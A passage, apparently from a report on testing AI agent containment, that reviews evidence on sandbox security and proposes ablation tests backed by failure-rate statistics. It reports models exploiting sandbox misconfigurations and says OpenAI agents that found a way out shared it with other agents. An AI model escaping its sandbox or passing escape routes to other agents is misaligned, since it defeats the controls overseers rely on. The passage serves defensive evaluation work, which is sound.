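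The closest evidence comes from the laboratories. Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations of pre-release models and found no case in which a model broke through its sandbox to reach forbidden external resources. It did find that models had used misconfigurations, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox. This wasn't a controlled test of the defences, because the runs were ordinary evaluations and Anthropic's own monitors did the searching. Both companies now use their models to look for weaknesses in their sandboxes, but they gave no success rates in their August posts.

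Tests of offensive skill don't fill the gap either. The Frontier AI Trends Report from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes how Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on a simulated company network. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

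A useful test would run the same tasks with all the controls in place and then with each one removed in turn, so operators could tell which controls prevent failures that the others miss. It would also need many runs to show that failures are rare. If a system completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. After 36 clean runs, the failure rate could still be about 8%.

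Even 30,000 runs would be too few if the agents could learn from each other. At OpenAI, agents that found a way out shared it with the rest, so one success could turn into many. The test should include groups of agents that run for days with the shared services they would have in production.
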